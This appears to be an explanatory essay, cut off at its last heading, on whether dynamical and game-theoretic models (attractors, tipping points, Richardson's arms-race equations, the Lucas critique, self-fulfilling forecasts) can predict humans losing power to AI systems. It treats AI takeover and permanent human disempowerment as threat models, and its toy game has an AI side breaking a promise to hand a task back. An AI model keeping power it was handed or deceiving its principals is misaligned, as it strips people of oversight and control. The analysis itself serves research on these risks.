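# Strategic foresight and the limits of dynamical models of power between humans and AI

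## What attractor and tipping models say about power

Dynamical models of power describe how the balance between two sides shifts over time under a fixed rule. A researcher picks a quantity to follow, writes down how fast it changes at each value, and works out where it ends up. Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations, in which each country arms in response to the other, are an early example. More recently, researchers have written such models for humans and AI systems. Readers tend to conclude from them either that the balance drifts toward some resting point or that it has a threshold beyond which humans cannot regain their influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe the worry behind the threshold claim in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. Once human decision-making has eroded far enough, the skills,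 institutions and political standing that people would need to reclaim it may no longer exist.

Most such models contain actors who react to the present. Governments, companies and perhaps AI systems can also use strategic foresight, which here means anticipating the drift and acting to change it. Judging how much difference this makes requires a few concepts from dynamical systems and two from game theory.

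Let x, the model's state variable (the quantity it tracks), be the AI side's share of effective power. At x = 0 humans decide everything of consequence, at x = 1 AI systems do, and somewhere in between is a mixed state in which both hold substantial power. There is no agreed way to measure x. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, also puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but offers the scale only as "conceptual shorthand". Reducing power to one number is also a strong assumption. A society where AI systems run the economy and humans command the army might have the same x as one with the roles reversed, but there is little reason to expect the two to develop alike.

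### One equation

Here is a rule for how x changes. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no data.

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)

The left side is the rate at which the AI share changes. At x = 0.3 the right side is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.021, so the share falls. At x = 0.5 it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.025, so the share rises. The rate is zero only at x = 0, 0.4 and 1.

A system that starts below 0.4 moves toward 0, and one that starts above 0.4 moves toward 1. The values 0 and 1 are therefore attractors, states toward which a system moves from any nearby starting point. The value 0.4 is a tipping point, a threshold that separates starting points leading to different end states. A mixed state can stay at exactly 0.4, but any small disturbance will send it toward 0 or 1. If two societies start at 0.39 and 0.41, after about 17 units of time the lower one is near 0.1 and the upper one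 near 0.9. For much of that period both change little, and the upper society takes more than half of it to reach 0.5.

The equation's form comes from a standard model of imitation. Suppose x is the share of organisations that let AI systems make their decisions, and that doing so becomes more profitable as more organisations do it, because suppliers and customers have adapted. It is unprofitable when x is below 40 percent and profitable above that. Then (x − 0.4) is the payoff advantage of delegating, x(1 − x) measures how often the two kinds of organisation meet, and their product is the speed at which the better-performing practice spreads by copying. *Regression Functions as Fields on Covariate Space* (2026) derives the same form, with a general threshold, for imitation in a coordination game, where each player does best by matching the others.

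A mixed state can be stable in a different game. *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control* (2024) compares the coordination case with one in which the rarer option has the higher payoff, where every start strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same stable mixture. In the illustration, reversing the last bracket to (0.4 − x) is enough to produce this result. The rate is then +0.021 at x = 0.3 and −0.025 at x = 0.5, so x moves toward shared power at 0.4. Published models also differ on this point. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, gives conditions under which coexistence is the only equilibrium and is stable from every start. The fragility of a mixed state therefore follows from an assumption about feedback, roughly that power makes it easier to get more power, and this assumption is the first thing to check if one doubts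 the conclusion.

The phrase "tipping point" covers two different events, which give people who look ahead different opportunities to act. *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) traces the term to studies of white flight from American neighbourhoods in the 1950s and finds that scientists now use it in more than one technical sense. In one, a shock pushes the state across the threshold, as when a severe winter kills much of a population. In the other, outside conditions change until the present state can no longer persist. The paper's example of this is Lake Veluwemeer in the Netherlands. Nutrients flowing into the lake slowly clouded the water until the underwater plants began to die, which clouded it further. In the late 1960s the lake turned murky, and it proved very hard to restore. Lamberson and Page, in a Santa Fe Institute working paper, make a similar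 distinction between a "direct" tip, where gradual change in a variable makes that same variable jump, and a "contextual" tip, where gradual change in something else causes the jump.

In the illustration, a shock pushes x past the threshold, from 0.39 to 0.41, whereas a change of conditions moves the threshold itself. If AI systems became cheap enough to lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, the AI share in a society at 0.3 would stop shrinking and start growing at a rate of 0.021, even though the society had done nothing. Van Nes and colleagues explain that a state gradually losing its stability can show measurable early-warning signs, while a sudden shock to a stable system comes with none.

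### Why rest is not yet irreversibility

A share that settles near 1 has stopped changing, but the equation is poor evidence about whether it could ever fall again. An attractor draws in only nearby values, so a push that took the share from 0.95 to 0.35 would leave it below the threshold, and it would continue down to 0. A change in conditions could have the same effect without any push. For example, raising the threshold to 0.8 would make a share of 0.7 shrink instead of grow.

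An absorbing state cannot be left once entered. Taken literally, the equation has such a state at exactly x = 1, because the factor (1 − x) is then zero and stays zero. This follows from the assumption that practices spread only by copying. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of such equations, describes imitation as "non-innovative", meaning that a practice that has died out never reappears, since nobody is left to copy it from. But people can also revive a practice from books or invent it again.

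Suppose humans win back 1 percent of the AI side's share per unit of time. The equation gains a term, −0.01x. The upper resting place slips from 1 to about 0.983, and the tipping point rises to about 0.417. An attractor that leaves humans badly off remains, but the system can no longer stay at total AI control. If the rate of recovery exceeds 9 percent, the upper resting place disappears and every starting point leads to 0. A claim of irreversibility therefore depends on the size of terms like this one, which a modeller may have left out for simplicity. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a model of people losing skills they hand to AI, includes a small relearning term and accordingly calls total skill loss "near-absorbing rather than strictly absorbing".

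The two ideas differ even more once chance is included. Hou, Yan and Zhou (2026), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes*, study animal populations that shrink when they become too sparse. With suitable constants, the equation in their worked example is identical to the illustrative one. Its two attractors, extinction and a thriving population, look alike in the equation but behave quite differently when individual births and deaths happen at random. Extinction is absorbing, because a population with no members has no offspring. The thriving state is long-lived but not permanent, because a run of bad luck eventually takes the population below the threshold and down to zero. The expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, however, and may be longer than any period that matters.

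A biological fact made extinction permanent, and nobody could have inferred that fact from the curve. A model of power needs an equivalent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly requires one, defining permanent disempowerment as the loss of human influence together with the lasting absence of any realistic means to restore it. Dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists developments that might supply the equivalent, including institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence and a global concentration of power. MacAskill is not very confident that they will occur. These developments may be good reasons to fear an absorbing state, but they come from outside the equation and need their own evidence.

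### Nobody in the equation knows the equation

In the society at 0.41, each organisation looks at how its neighbours are doing today, sees that delegating works slightly better, and delegates a little more. These small decisions add up to a complete transfer of power. No one in the model chose that result, and possibly no one wanted it, but no one could have foreseen it either, because the actors are myopic and respond only to present conditions and payoffs.

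A forward-looking actor chooses by weighing the expected future consequences, including how others will respond. When the share is 0.41, such an actor would see that a push of just over 0.01 would reverse the process, but that the same reversal would take a push of more than 0.5 once the share reached 0.91. An actor who favours the AI side would make the same calculation in the other direction at 0.39. People who understood the equation would therefore have most reason to act near the threshold, where it shows the slowest drift of any mixed state. Whether they would act depends on how much they care about the future and what they expect from each other.

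In game theory, the discount factor, written δ, measures how much a player cares about the future. It lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to today's, so a higher δ means more patience. In a two-period example with invented payoffs, the human side can keep a task and get 5 in each period, or hand it to the AI side and get 8 in the first period. If the humans hand it over, the AI side chooses in the second period whether to give it back. Giving it back leaves humans with 5 and the AI side with 2, while keeping it leaves humans with 1 and the AI side with 6. The AI side promises beforehand to give the task back.

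The solution starts from the last decision, which is the AI side's choice whether to return the task. The AI side gets 6 for keeping the task and 2 for returning it, so it will keep it, and its promise to return it is worthless. Knowing this, the human side compares 5 + 5δ for keeping the task with 8 + δ for handing it over. The two are equal at δ = 0.75. At δ = 0.9 they are 9.5 and 8.9, so the human side keeps the task. The human side's plan to keep the task and the AI side's plan to hold on to it if it ever gets it form a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every threat and promise would be worth carrying out when the time came. Handing the task over in the belief that it will come back can't be part of such an equilibrium, because the AI side would do better by breaking its promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.

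With δ = 0.5, keeping the task totals 7.5 and handing it over totals 8.5, so the human side now hands it over, knowing that it will not come back. A myopic human side, which compares only 8 with 5, does the same. Foresight may not change the behaviour of an impatient actor, so an observer who sees people drifting toward a bad end state cannot infer that they failed to see it.

### Where foresight could enter

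People who see where the process is heading might react differently, even if the payoffs and the participants stay the same. In the copying story, each organisation responds to the share of others that delegate now. If it responds instead to the share it expects, the last bracket becomes (expected x − 0.4), and whether x rises or falls depends on the expected share rather than the current one. For example, when the actual share is 0.38, it rises at about 0.012 per unit of time if everyone expects 0.45, and falls at the same speed if everyone expects 0.35.

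They might also change the rules or the payoffs. The 0.4 in the equation would then no longer be fixed, because laws, taxes or contracts could change it. *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control* adds a controller that steers the population to a chosen equilibrium. In politics, the controller would be one of the players, with interests of its own. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes decisions, which would be an intervention of this sort.

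A change in who the actors are goes deeper. States could form a bloc, a company could merge with its rival, or a legislature could give AI systems a formal vote. Moon and Boudreaux call that last possibility "AI enfranchisement" and treat it as one way human agency erodes, because it changes who belongs to the groups that can decide an outcome. An equation with a single x assumes two fixed sides. If some humans ally with some AI systems against other humans and other AI systems, x might keep its value but no longer describe the contest.

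Economists have worked out one version of the changed reaction in detail. Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2003), in *Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics*, replace the myopic agents of evolutionary models with rational ones who can revise their choices only at random moments, and so must anticipate what everyone else will do in the meantime. When people are patient enough relative to these delays, self-fulfilling expectations can move a society away from a resting point that it would never leave through myopic copying. Some resting points are still stable under foresight, and Oyama and colleagues call one "absorbing", in a different sense from the one above, if every correctly foreseen path that starts near it leads back to it. They also observe that several such paths can begin at the same point, so the process is no longer a dynamical system. A forecast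 from x alone would then be incomplete even with perfect data.

Anyone using an attractor or tipping model of human and AI power should therefore ask whether foresight removes the attractors, moves them, or only changes how fast the share approaches them. If foresight removes them, the share no longer tends to 0 or 1 when actors can see those ends coming. If it moves them, the share still settles, but elsewhere, perhaps at a mixed state. If it changes only the speed, the original forecast holds with a later or earlier date. For example, if the right side of the illustrative equation is multiplied by 0.1, the society that began at 0.41 still approaches 1, but it takes about 170 units of time to reach 0.9 instead of 17, which gives people ten times as long to change the rules.

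## Do the equations describe habits or choices?

A coefficient is a fixed number in an equation that sets how strongly one thing affects another. In a model of power, most coefficients describe how people have behaved so far, so a forecast based on them assumes that people will keep behaving that way. The first check on such a model is to ask whether each coefficient would stay the same if the actors understood the model. Arms races are a useful example of this check because researchers have argued about one pair of equations describing them for about a century.

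### Richardson's equations

Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model follows the armaments of two countries, x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first country arms faster the more its rival has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax slows its arming, because existing weapons are tiring and expensive to keep up. The constant g is its grievance, which is positive when the country is dissatisfied and negative when it is content. The letters l, b and h play the same roles for the second country. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that if both countries scrap all their weapons but keep their grievances, they start arming again at the rates g and h.

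A race settles if the two countries' reactions to each other shrink with each round. The first country stops changing its armaments when x = (ky + g)/a, so one more weapon on the other side raises this resting level by k/a. Likewise, one more weapon in the first country raises the second country's resting level by l/b. If the first country adds a weapon, the second eventually adds l/b, the first then adds (k/a)(l/b), and so on. These additions shrink toward zero if kl/ab is less than 1, that is, if ab is greater than kl.

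The algebra gives the same condition. Let X and Y be the distances from the resting point, so that dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Solutions combine terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ satisfies λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two roots are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both roots are negative and every disturbance fades. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive and almost any disturbance grows.

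Two invented cases both use a = b = 0.5 per year, so ab is 0.25. A calm pair of countries has k = l = 0.2 and g = h = 3, which makes kl 0.04. A nervous pair has k = l = 0.6 and g = h = −1, which makes kl 0.36. Both pairs have a resting point at 10 weapons each. If both countries start at 11, the calm pair falls to 10.05 after ten years, while the nervous pair rises to 12.7 after ten years and 30 after thirty. If the nervous pair starts at 9, both countries disarm completely in about 23 years, so 10 is a tipping point for them. The nervous countries are content with each other, since g and h are negative, but they still race if they start above 10. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent is really defensiveness, which k and l represent.

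Richardson found a runaway case in the years before the First World War. He put France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, and assumed for simplicity that k = l and a = b. The yearly increase in the four countries' total defence spending should then rise in a straight line with the total. Spending was £199.2 million in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913, and the yearly increases lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 that reaches zero at about £195 million. So k exceeded a by about 0.73 per year. Spending above £195 million more than doubled every year, from £4.2 million in 1909 to £94 million in 1913.

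Taken literally, this result implies that if the governments of 1909 had jointly cut just over 2 percent, the total would have dropped below £195 million and then kept falling by itself. But the equation was fitted to the behavior of governments that did not know it, so the fit can't show what they would have done if they had known it.

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) argued that large groups can be treated as deterministic because they behave more regularly than individuals, but he called this treatment "a caricature".

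### The record

Later researchers tried to estimate k and l from military spending. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews this work and reports that most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Spending by India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 gave better evidence that each reacted to the other in a stable way, but the relation seemed to break down after 1997, about the time both became nuclear powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that researchers did not all agree on whether the two were in an arms race. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, tested the model on data from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and one of its important predictions failed.

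These failures are hard to interpret. Smith points out that every test also depends on choices about how to measure arms, how long reactions take and what else to control for, so a bad result may come from one of those choices. A good result can also mislead. Even if the two sides weren't reacting to each other, spending could have risen exponentially before 1914 because of pressures inside each country or because both were reacting to a third.

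The breakdown after 1997 is evidence against treating k and l as constants. It is weaker evidence that foresight changed them, because nuclear weapons also changed what each government could gain from more conventional spending. A government that looked only at present conditions might have changed its response just as much.

### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect coefficients to move. Governments were using statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons were invalid even if the models forecast well from one quarter to the next. His argument has two premises:

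1. The equations of an economic model consist of decision rules that people and firms have chosen as the best for their situation.
2. The best rule changes when the things they need to anticipate, such as prices or taxes, start to follow a different pattern.

A change in policy therefore changes the equations themselves, so we cannot use the old equations to predict the new policy's effect.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how firms respond to tax changes, assuming that firms expect every change to be permanent. But a government fighting a recession offers a credit so that firms will buy now rather than later, and this works best if they expect the credit to end.

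A hypothetical $100 machine and 10 percent credit illustrate the size of the error. Lucas's figures are 14 percent a year for the cost of capital and 15 percent for depreciation, so without a credit, a year's use of the machine costs $29. A permanent credit lowers both the purchase price and the resale price by 10 percent, which reduces the cost of a year's use by $2.90, to $26.10.

Now suppose the credit is on one year and off the next, and firms know this. A firm that buys in a credit year pays $90, plus $12.60 for capital, and ends the year with a machine worth $85, because new ones cost $100 again. Its cost is $17.60. A firm that buys in a year without the credit pays $114 including capital and ends with a machine worth $76.50, so its cost is $37.50. The difference is $19.90, about seven times the saving from the permanent credit. In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want responds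 in proportion to the saving, so a forecaster using the Hall–Jorgenson method would underestimate the effect of switching on the credit by a factor of about seven. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor is about 4.5. Lucas expected both figures to shrink somewhat in a model where firms adjust more slowly.

A coefficient in a model of power can go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers estimate how readily organisations hand decisions to AI systems to save money, using data from years when organisations expected to be able to take those decisions back. If a government then announces a cap on delegation that starts next year and exempts existing arrangements, organisations have a reason to delegate at once, and the AI share jumps above what the coefficient predicts before the cap takes effect. If organisations instead come to believe they can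 never take decisions back, fewer will delegate for the same saving than the coefficient predicts.

With two sides, each side's conduct is also part of the other's situation, so changing how one side responds can change how the other does. Suppose a treaty lowers l from 0.6 to 0.4 in the nervous pair. If k stays at 0.6, kl falls from 0.36 to 0.24, just below the limit of 0.25, and the race becomes stable. But the first country may expect a weaker response and find building more attractive. If it raises k to 0.7, kl is 0.28 and the race is unstable again. It might instead feel safer and lower k. The condition that ab must exceed kl is correct throughout, but no one can use it to judge the treaty without knowing how k depends on l.

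### Optimal plans can look like habits

Even so, a model with Richardson's form can describe deliberate choices. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, rewrote the equations in terms of each country's optimal weapons stock given the other's. In 1975, according to Smith, Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from optimising strategies in a nuclear war. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* models a game in several stages, in which each side adopts the best strategy against the other's and adjusts its moves to current arms levels. If the costs are quadratic, the build-up has the same structure as Richardson's model, and an analyst could calculate the coefficients from the game instead of assuming them.

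A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows how a plan can look like a habit. A country wants a certain level of arms. At each moment it bears a cost equal to the square of its distance from that level plus four times the square of its speed of change, and it minimises the discounted total of these costs over the whole future. Its best plan is to close a constant fraction of the gap per unit of time, which is what the coefficient a describes. If r is the rate at which it discounts the future, then

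a = (√(r² + 1) − r)/2

A country that does not discount the future has a = 0.5 per year. One with a discount rate of r = 0.75, or a discount factor of about 0.47 per year, has a = 0.25. Both countries are planning ahead, although an observer would see a mechanical drift toward the target, and a would change if their patience changed.

Looking ahead can also change whether an arms race settles. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) describe a model in which each country divides its income between consumption and weapons to maximize its discounted benefit. If the countries are myopic, the resting point is stable. If they predict future arms levels from the current speed of the build-up and invest accordingly, the stability of the resting point is "in question".

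The calm pair can illustrate this. Let each country react to the level its rival will reach in T years if the present rate of change continues. When both countries move together, their equation becomes

(1 − 0.2T) dx/dt = 3 − 0.3x

At T = 2 the pair closes the gap to 10 at a rate of 0.5 per year instead of 0.3. When T is above 5, the bracket on the left is negative and the pair moves away from 10. Beckmann and colleagues find a related condition for a version in which each side reacts to changes in the other's aggressiveness. The conflict settles if both sides respond less than one for one. But extrapolating a trend is also a habit. A country that understood the equations would expect the calm pair's build-ups to slow down, and would have no reason to react so strongly.

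### How much the Lucas critique matters in practice

Economists who built the models Lucas attacked mostly accepted his logic and asked for evidence that it mattered. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) traces the dispute through the 1970s and 1980s. Franco Modigliani said he objected to the applications, not the principle. Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of a change in policy only when it affects them directly. Stanley Fischer complained that Lucas had asserted the critique's practical importance without demonstrating it. When Lucas replied in a letter that there was "a mountain of evidence", Fischer answered that this evidence consisted of examples, not demonstrations.

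Others ran tests, mainly on the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. Alan Blinder looked for breaks in a simple version of it between 1955 and 1987 and found none that were statistically significant. Olivier Blanchard studied the effect of an abrupt policy change in 1979, when the US Federal Reserve under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, tightened monetary policy and switched its target from interest rates to the money supply. Blanchard took a Phillips curve estimated in 1978, added the later years one at a time, and found that its coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change, as Lucas would have predicted.

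Blanchard's results suggest that coefficients in one economy can differ in how far they depend on expectations. This may be partly because bond traders lose money quickly if they misjudge the central bank, while many wages stay fixed for a year or more. Blanchard noted that the wage coefficients might have held either because people went on forming expectations in the old way or because expectations had little influence on wages in the first place. The evidence is also unsettled, since Goutsmedt and colleagues note that tests by John Taylor in 1984 contradicted some of Blanchard's findings.

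In a model of power, whether a coefficient would move enough to alter the forecast is an empirical question, and a critic does not answer it by showing only that the coefficient could move. If k − a is 0.73, the race may still be explosive after a 10 percent change in k. If kl is 0.24 and ab is 0.25, a 10 percent increase in k raises kl above ab and reverses the outcome.

### Choices that have no coefficient

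This check misses choices that the model leaves out. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, argues that a model of an arms race must at least let states choose whether to build in each period, accumulate arms, and attack whenever they wish. Fearon found no existing model with all three features. In Richardson's equations, states react automatically and never decide to fight. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to arm whatever the other does, includes the choice to arm, but arms do not accumulate and states cannot use them.

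In the simplest version of Fearon's own model, two identical states decide each period whether to buy one more unit of arms, and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient enough and want each other's territory enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). That is 1 unit if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, 3 if it needs 1.5 to 1, and 11 if it needs 1.1 to 1.

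In Fearon's model, existing arms cost nothing to keep, and the two states stop building because more arms would no longer make a successful attack possible. An observer who saw them build up and then stop could still fit Richardson's equations to the data and interpret the levelling off as fatigue. A new weapon that lowered m would restart the race, and no estimate of a from earlier years would have predicted it.

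In a version where more arms raise the odds of victory gradually, the states may also fight at the outset if building up to a stable level would cost so much that they prefer an even chance of winning a war now. They would then go to war to avoid an arms race, so the race would never happen and spending data would show nothing unusual. Asking whether k or l would change doesn't help find such a case, because the equations leave out the decision to fight. A model of humans and AI systems might similarly leave out a government's power to shut systems down or a developer's decision not to release them.

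### Signs of a habit, a constraint or a choice

The name a modeller gives a coefficient is a poor guide to whether it describes a habit or a choice. Smith lists three readings of a and b that all produce the same equation: exhaustion from spending, the speed at which a country moves toward the level it wants, and bureaucratic inertia. A government that understood the model could do little about an empty treasury, but it could quickly change its target. It is unclear whether it could make its bureaucracy work faster.

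People can usually measure a physical constraint without watching how anyone behaves. An engineer can work out how long a shipyard or a data centre takes to build, and that time will be much the same for owners with very different aims. Owners can't shorten the job by reading the model, though better technology may shorten it, and Lucas allowed that technological change also makes coefficients drift.

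A habit tends to persist after it has stopped being useful. If wage setters went on forming expectations in the old way after 1979, that would be an example. But regularity alone is weak evidence of habit. Before the First World War, Britain had a deliberate policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. This would look like a very steady coefficient in naval data, but a government could have dropped the policy once the reasons for it had gone.

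A choice is easiest to detect when expected future conditions change before present ones do. For example, when a legislature passes a law that takes effect in two years, current costs and rules stay the same at first. If people change their behavior at once, they are looking ahead. If they change it only when the law takes effect, they may be myopic, or they may have been unable to act sooner.

Many coefficients combine a choice with a constraint. In the copying model of AI delegation, the high-AI resting point persists unless humans win back more than 9 percent of the AI side's share per unit of time. A rate of 1 percent may reflect how much people currently choose to practise skills they rarely use. If they could reach 12 percent by training harder, the resting point depends on whether anyone pays for the training. If human learning cannot exceed 5 percent, the resting point will persist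 however well people understand the model, unless they find another way to change the equation.

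## Does publishing the forecast change the outcome?

Publishing a forecast about people can change what they do. If a respected model implies that humans will probably lose control of AI systems, governments that believe the forecast might tighten their rules and thereby make it wrong. Companies might instead conclude that resistance is pointless and hand over more decisions to AI, which would help the forecast come true. Social scientists use the term reflexivity for cases like these, where beliefs or theories about a social system change how it behaves. Lucas's argument was about people who adjust to a new policy, but a forecast can change behaviour even if every policy stays the same.

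### Self-fulfilling prophecies and the Oedipus effect

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the idea, Merton meant "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He illustrated this with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is healthy, but a rumour that it is insolvent makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. Because a bank lends out most of its deposits, it can't repay everyone at once, and it fails. Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers, which left those workers few jobs except strikebreaking.

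The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. A prediction can also prevent the event. One of Popper's examples is a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believe it will sell on the third day, so prices fall early and the forecast is wrong.

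Popper also had a more general objection to predicting history. The course of history depends partly on what people come to know, and nobody can predict today what people will first discover tomorrow. The objection applies to a forecast about AI if the outcome depends on, say, a method of controlling AI systems that no one has thought of yet. It applies even if the forecaster keeps the forecast secret.

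### A forecast that stays correct

A published forecast can change the outcome and still be correct, as Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon showed the same year in a paper on election forecasts. Some economists had concluded that public forecasts of the economy could not succeed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Prediction* (2023), trace this view to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

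Let P be the published probability that humans lose control of AI systems, and let R(P) be the actual probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is correct if P = R(P), which makes P a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous and bounded.

For a single probability, the proof uses the gap R(P) − P. R(P) always lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least 0 when P = 0 and at most 0 when P = 1. Since R is continuous, the gap has no jumps and must be zero for some P from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

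Three invented versions of R show how much the theorem leaves open. In the first, R = 0.8 − 0.5P, so a warning makes people more careful. Publishing a forecast of 0.8 alarms people and lowers the risk to 0.4. Publishing 0.4 makes them relax, which raises the risk to 0.6. If the forecaster keeps publishing the latest risk, the next values are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525, and the forecasts settle at about 0.53.

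In the second version, people react three times as strongly, so R = 1 − 1.5P. The fixed point is 0.4, and a forecaster who publishes exactly 0.4 is right. But one who starts at 0.42 and keeps correcting will publish 0.37, 0.45, 0.33, 0.50, 0.25, 0.63, 0.06 and 0.91. The risk can't fall below zero, so the next forecast is 0, and then they alternate between 1 and 0. Each correction multiplies the error by the slope of R, which is −1.5 here and −0.5 in the first version. Corrections that start near a fixed point therefore converge to it if the slope there is between −1 and 1. A forecaster could still approach 0.4 in the second version by moving only halfway to the new estimate each time, which gives 0.42, 0.395 and 0.401.

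Warnings can also discourage people. In the third version, R rises with P in an S shape:

R = 0.1 + 0.8(3P² − 2P³)

This curve has fixed points at about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. Repeatedly correcting a forecast moves it from 0.45 down to 0.15, or from 0.55 up to 0.85. If forecasters in two otherwise identical societies published 0.15 and 0.85, both would be right, and the second forecast's accuracy would hide that it had helped make humans lose control.

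### When no correct forecast exists or no one can find it

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon's proof treats the number of voters as continuous, although it is a whole number. Suppose three people each go to a bar if the published forecast is at most one visitor, and otherwise stay at home. A forecast of 0 or 1 brings all three, and a forecast of 2 or 3 brings nobody, so every forecast is wrong. In a large electorate whose members respond differently, rounding to whole voters usually makes little difference, and a probability doesn't have to be a whole number. Aubert also objected that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society. This second objection is more serious for P, because the theorem assumes that R is continuous, and only evidence about people can show whether it is.

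Governments often act when a number crosses a threshold, which makes R, the actual risk as a function of the published forecast, jump. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if the published risk is above 0.5, and lowers the actual risk from 0.7 to 0.2. Then no forecast is correct, because any forecast of 0.5 or less leaves the risk at 0.7 and any higher forecast lowers it to 0.2. If each forecast is corrected to match the risk it produced, the forecasts alternate between 0.7 and 0.2 forever.

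Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to know R to calculate it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. For example, if half the people in the first version ignore the forecast and act as if there were no risk, R becomes 0.8 − 0.25P and the fixed point moves from 0.53 to 0.64. An election forecaster can learn about R from past elections, but humans would lose control at most once, or too rarely to provide a record. Someone forecasting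 this loss would therefore have to guess R from how people responded to earlier warnings.

### Copying others or doing the opposite

The slope of R depends partly on how people respond to each other. Actions are strategic complements when people want to do more as others do more, and strategic substitutes when they want to do less. Withdrawals from a shaky bank are complements, while trips on a particular road are substitutes because each extra driver slows the rest.

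Palacio-Vera models a large group in which each member decides whether to contribute to a common good. "Trackers" contribute if they expect enough others to do so, and "hermits" contribute if they expect too few others to. After each round, everyone corrects their expectation by a fraction α of their last error.

The results are easy to check in a simplified linear version. Let h be the share of hermits, and suppose a mistaken forecast moves everyone's expectation away from the level where the group would settle. Contributions then differ from that level by (1 − 2h) times the mistake, and each round of correction multiplies the mistake by 1 − 2αh.

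If everyone is a hermit and corrects fully, this factor is −1 and contributions swing up and down forever. At α = 0.75 it is −0.5, so the swings die out. With equal numbers of hermits and trackers, the two reactions cancel and the forecast has no effect on total contributions. If everyone is a tracker, the factor is 1 and whatever people expect happens, so the mistake never fades.

Palacio-Vera concludes that the obstacle to a correct public forecast differs between groups. With a substantial share of hermits, the group usually returns to a level that depends on its members' incentives, so the forecaster has to work out that level but doesn't need to know how many people will believe the forecast. Among trackers, any forecast comes true if everyone fully believes it, so the obstacle is credibility. For example, if forecasters announce that 7/8 of trackers will contribute but know that the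 actual share will be half of whatever they announce, their public forecast is wrong but their private forecast of 7/16 is right.

For AI, the common good might be a supply of trained people who can take over from AI systems. Suppose forecasters publish a prediction that few companies will keep such staff. A hermit company keeps them because their skills will be scarce and valuable, while a tracker lets them go because its competitors are cutting the same cost. If competition on cost matters most, trackers probably dominate and publishing the forecast makes the shortage worse.

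The members of this group learn from past errors and don't look ahead. If they all understood the model and knew h, a group with many hermits would go straight to its settled level, because that is the only possible outcome, and a mistaken forecast would have no effect. A group of trackers has many possible outcomes, so its members would still need some way to know which one to expect, and a forecast could provide it.

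### Performative prediction

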